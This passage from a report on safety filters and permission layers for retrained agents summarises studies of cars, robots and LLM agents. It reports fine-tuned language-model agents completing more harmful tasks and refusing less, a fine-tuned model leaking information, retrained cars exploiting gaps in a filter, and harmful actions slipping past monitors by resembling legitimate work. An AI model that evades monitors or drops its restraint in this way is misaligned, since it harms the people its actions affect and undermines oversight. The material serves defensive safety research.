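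No car crashed in any of the 20 training runs. The filter changed 13.7% of the original policies' actions and 6.1% of the retrained policies' actions. Emergency braking along the route fell from 3.1 to 0.23 uses per 1,000 steps. The retrained policies were also safer when run without the filter, with collisions falling from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. This is good evidence that the same filter can work for a policy before and after retraining, at least when the kind of task stays the same. But the filter has to be sound. In the same experiment, a weaker filter that looked only one step ahead allowed 0.05 collisions per kilometre during training.

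The retrained cars also made full use of what the filter allowed. When they replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on a roundabout, they drove 115 kilometres without a collision and cut the median travel time by 14%. The filter prevented every harm it listed, but it contains no rule about right of way, and the cars ignored right of way. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a car that was 3.89 seconds away. The retrained cars had an even chance of doing so at 1.39 seconds, and the other car sometimes had to brake sharply.

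A neural-network filter learned from data may be less reliable when the policy changes. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a learned filter on robots that handle soft objects. In one task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter. A pretrained, fixed filter cut this to 18.2%, while one that kept adapting to the current policy raised it to 80.2%. The paper concludes that the filter has to adapt to the policy and the environment to be consistently useful. An exact shield could not have made those runs less safe, so the drop came from errors in the learned filter. Such errors matter in practice because most filters for complicated robots are learned.

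Safety corrections can also put an agent in situations it handles badly. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compares two filters for robots that learned by imitating people. One changes the direction of an unsafe movement, which often pushed the robot into situations it had never trained on and struggled to get out of. The other only slows the robot along its planned path, and its success rate was 37% higher. After retraining, a filter that worked smoothly with the old policy may push the new one into unfamiliar situations, so the robot stays safe but may no longer finish its task.

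### Restraint in a language model's weights

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and stay within their instructions. This training changes the model's weights, so later training can undo it. A model's restraint can therefore differ widely between versions, as it did in Anthropic's weakened sandboxes.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. Early evidence came from Qi and colleagues in 2023, who found that this can happen with ordinary, harmless training data. Lyu and colleagues found the same in 2024 after training models on mathematics and medical knowledge. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, cite both and extend the question to agents. They fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of browsing the web or writing code, and then gave them harmful tasks:

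| Model and skill | Harmful tasks completed, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
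| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, but the last two columns suggest two different causes. Llama became much less likely to refuse. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more web tasks than before but still completed two to four times as many, because they had previously failed at most of the tasks they didn't refuse. Both had refused few harmful tasks even before fine-tuning, but their lack of skill had hidden this.

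Hahm and colleagues found that Llama's refusals nearly always began with "I cannot" or "I can't", and that fine-tuning made the model far more likely to begin its answers with an action. They therefore had another model search for phrases to put at the start of the agent's answers. Adding these phrases restored many refusals and lowered ordinary performance by less than two percentage points. The method needs no retraining, but like a rule in the system prompt, it isn't a permission layer.

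Removing bad examples from the training data may not prevent the problem. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on artificial records of tool use and then gave it an opportunity to leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of trials. Training on records that included harmful behaviour raised the rate to about 24%, and filtering out the harmful actions made no real difference. Even training on records that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%. The effect was narrow, as the fine-tuned models showed no scheming in other tests.

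A rule on who may receive the company's data applies equally to all these models, but more harm may still get past it after a fine-tune. The number of harmful actions an agent carries out is

harmful actions proposed × share of them that the layer lets through

Fine-tuning can raise the number of harmful actions an agent proposes, as these studies show. It can also change the share that the monitor stops, because that share depends on which harmful actions the agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions in a month and the monitor stops 95. After fine-tuning, it proposes 300, and more of them resemble legitimate work, so the monitor stops only 90% of them, or 270. The number of harmful actions that get through rises from 5 to 30, although the monitor hasn't changed.

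A published block rate therefore depends on both the layer and the agent it was tested with, unless the attacker could choose every call, as in the test of Sapien.

### Training a model to use less authority

Fine-tuning can also make an agent more restrained. In August 2026, Tu and Tu published an attempt to teach least privilege to Qwen3.5-4B, a small, 4-billion-parameter model that uses a command line and other tools. A separate program, called the broker, rates each action from 0 to 1 on six scales: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence. It rates the action beforehand based on the command and afterwards based on the observed effects, then keeps the higher rating.

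Each training task comes with the ratings that are enough to complete it. On each scale, the excess authority is

max(highest rating reached − rating the task needs, 0)

For example, a task might ask the agent to read a bug report and suggest a repair. Reading is enough, so an agent that also edits the file has used excess authority, even if the edit is correct. The reward is higher for finished tasks and lower when the agent uses excess authority. The largest single penalty is for proposing actions that the broker blocks, much as Xu and colleagues penalised interventions by their filter.

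After training on 1,500 tasks, the model completed 98.5% of test episodes without excess authority, compared with 64.4% before. The share of episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

The new habits did not carry over automatically to the 544 scenarios by Yang and colleagues, in which ordinary tools fail temporarily and more powerful ones are available. The trained model used more power than it needed in 45.0% of cases, almost the same as the original model's 45.2%. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of which imitated the style of those scenarios. This reduced the rate to 38.05% without making the model worse at other work. An explicit instruction to use the least privilege brought it down to 26.65%. The model can therefore learn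 this kind of restraint, but it needs training on similar situations.

Unlike a static list, learned restraint lets the model fit its behaviour to each request without anyone writing a policy for it. The ratings that define how much authority is enough are needed only in training. But the agent itself must then interpret the request, and attackers plant instructions to mislead the agent. Tu and Tu recommend using their method in addition to permission gates and sandboxes, because training can't guarantee that the model will stay within its limits.

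### What to check again after a fine-tune

A developer doesn't have to repeat every safety check for each new version of an agent. Which ones to repeat follows from what retraining can change:

| Check | After a fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Computing the shield, or proving that the rules prevent the named harms | Not needed if the environment, the tools and the failure set are the same |
| Confirming that every action passes through the monitor | Repeat, since new versions often come with new tools or settings |
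| Searching for errors in the layer | Repeat with the new agent, unless a proof rules such errors out |
| Measuring completed tasks and interventions | Repeat |
| Testing refusals and restraint | Repeat, counting refusals and failed attempts separately |
| Reviewing broad permissions, such as running code or querying a database | Repeat if the agent has gained skills |

If the layer intervenes less often after retraining, the agent may have learned to act safely, as Xu and colleagues' cars did, or it may have found a harmful action the layer doesn't block. Running the new agent in a simulator with the layer switched off helps distinguish these cases, because an agent that has become safer will also cause less harm there. The same test shows how much damage to expect if the layer fails. For an assistant, the simulator can be a set of invented accounts and files.

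For robots and simulated cars, researchers have kept a filter fixed, retrained the policy behind it and counted the accidents. None of the language-model studies described here fine-tunes an agent for new work behind an unchanged permission layer and compares how many harmful actions get through before and after. Hahm and colleagues measured what models do when asked to cause harm, but didn't test a fixed layer around them. Tu and Tu come closest because they ran both the original and the trained model behind the same broker, but they trained the model specifically to stay within its authority. Most companies fine-tune their agents to get more work done, and the evidence on refusals gives the most reason for concern about that kind of training.
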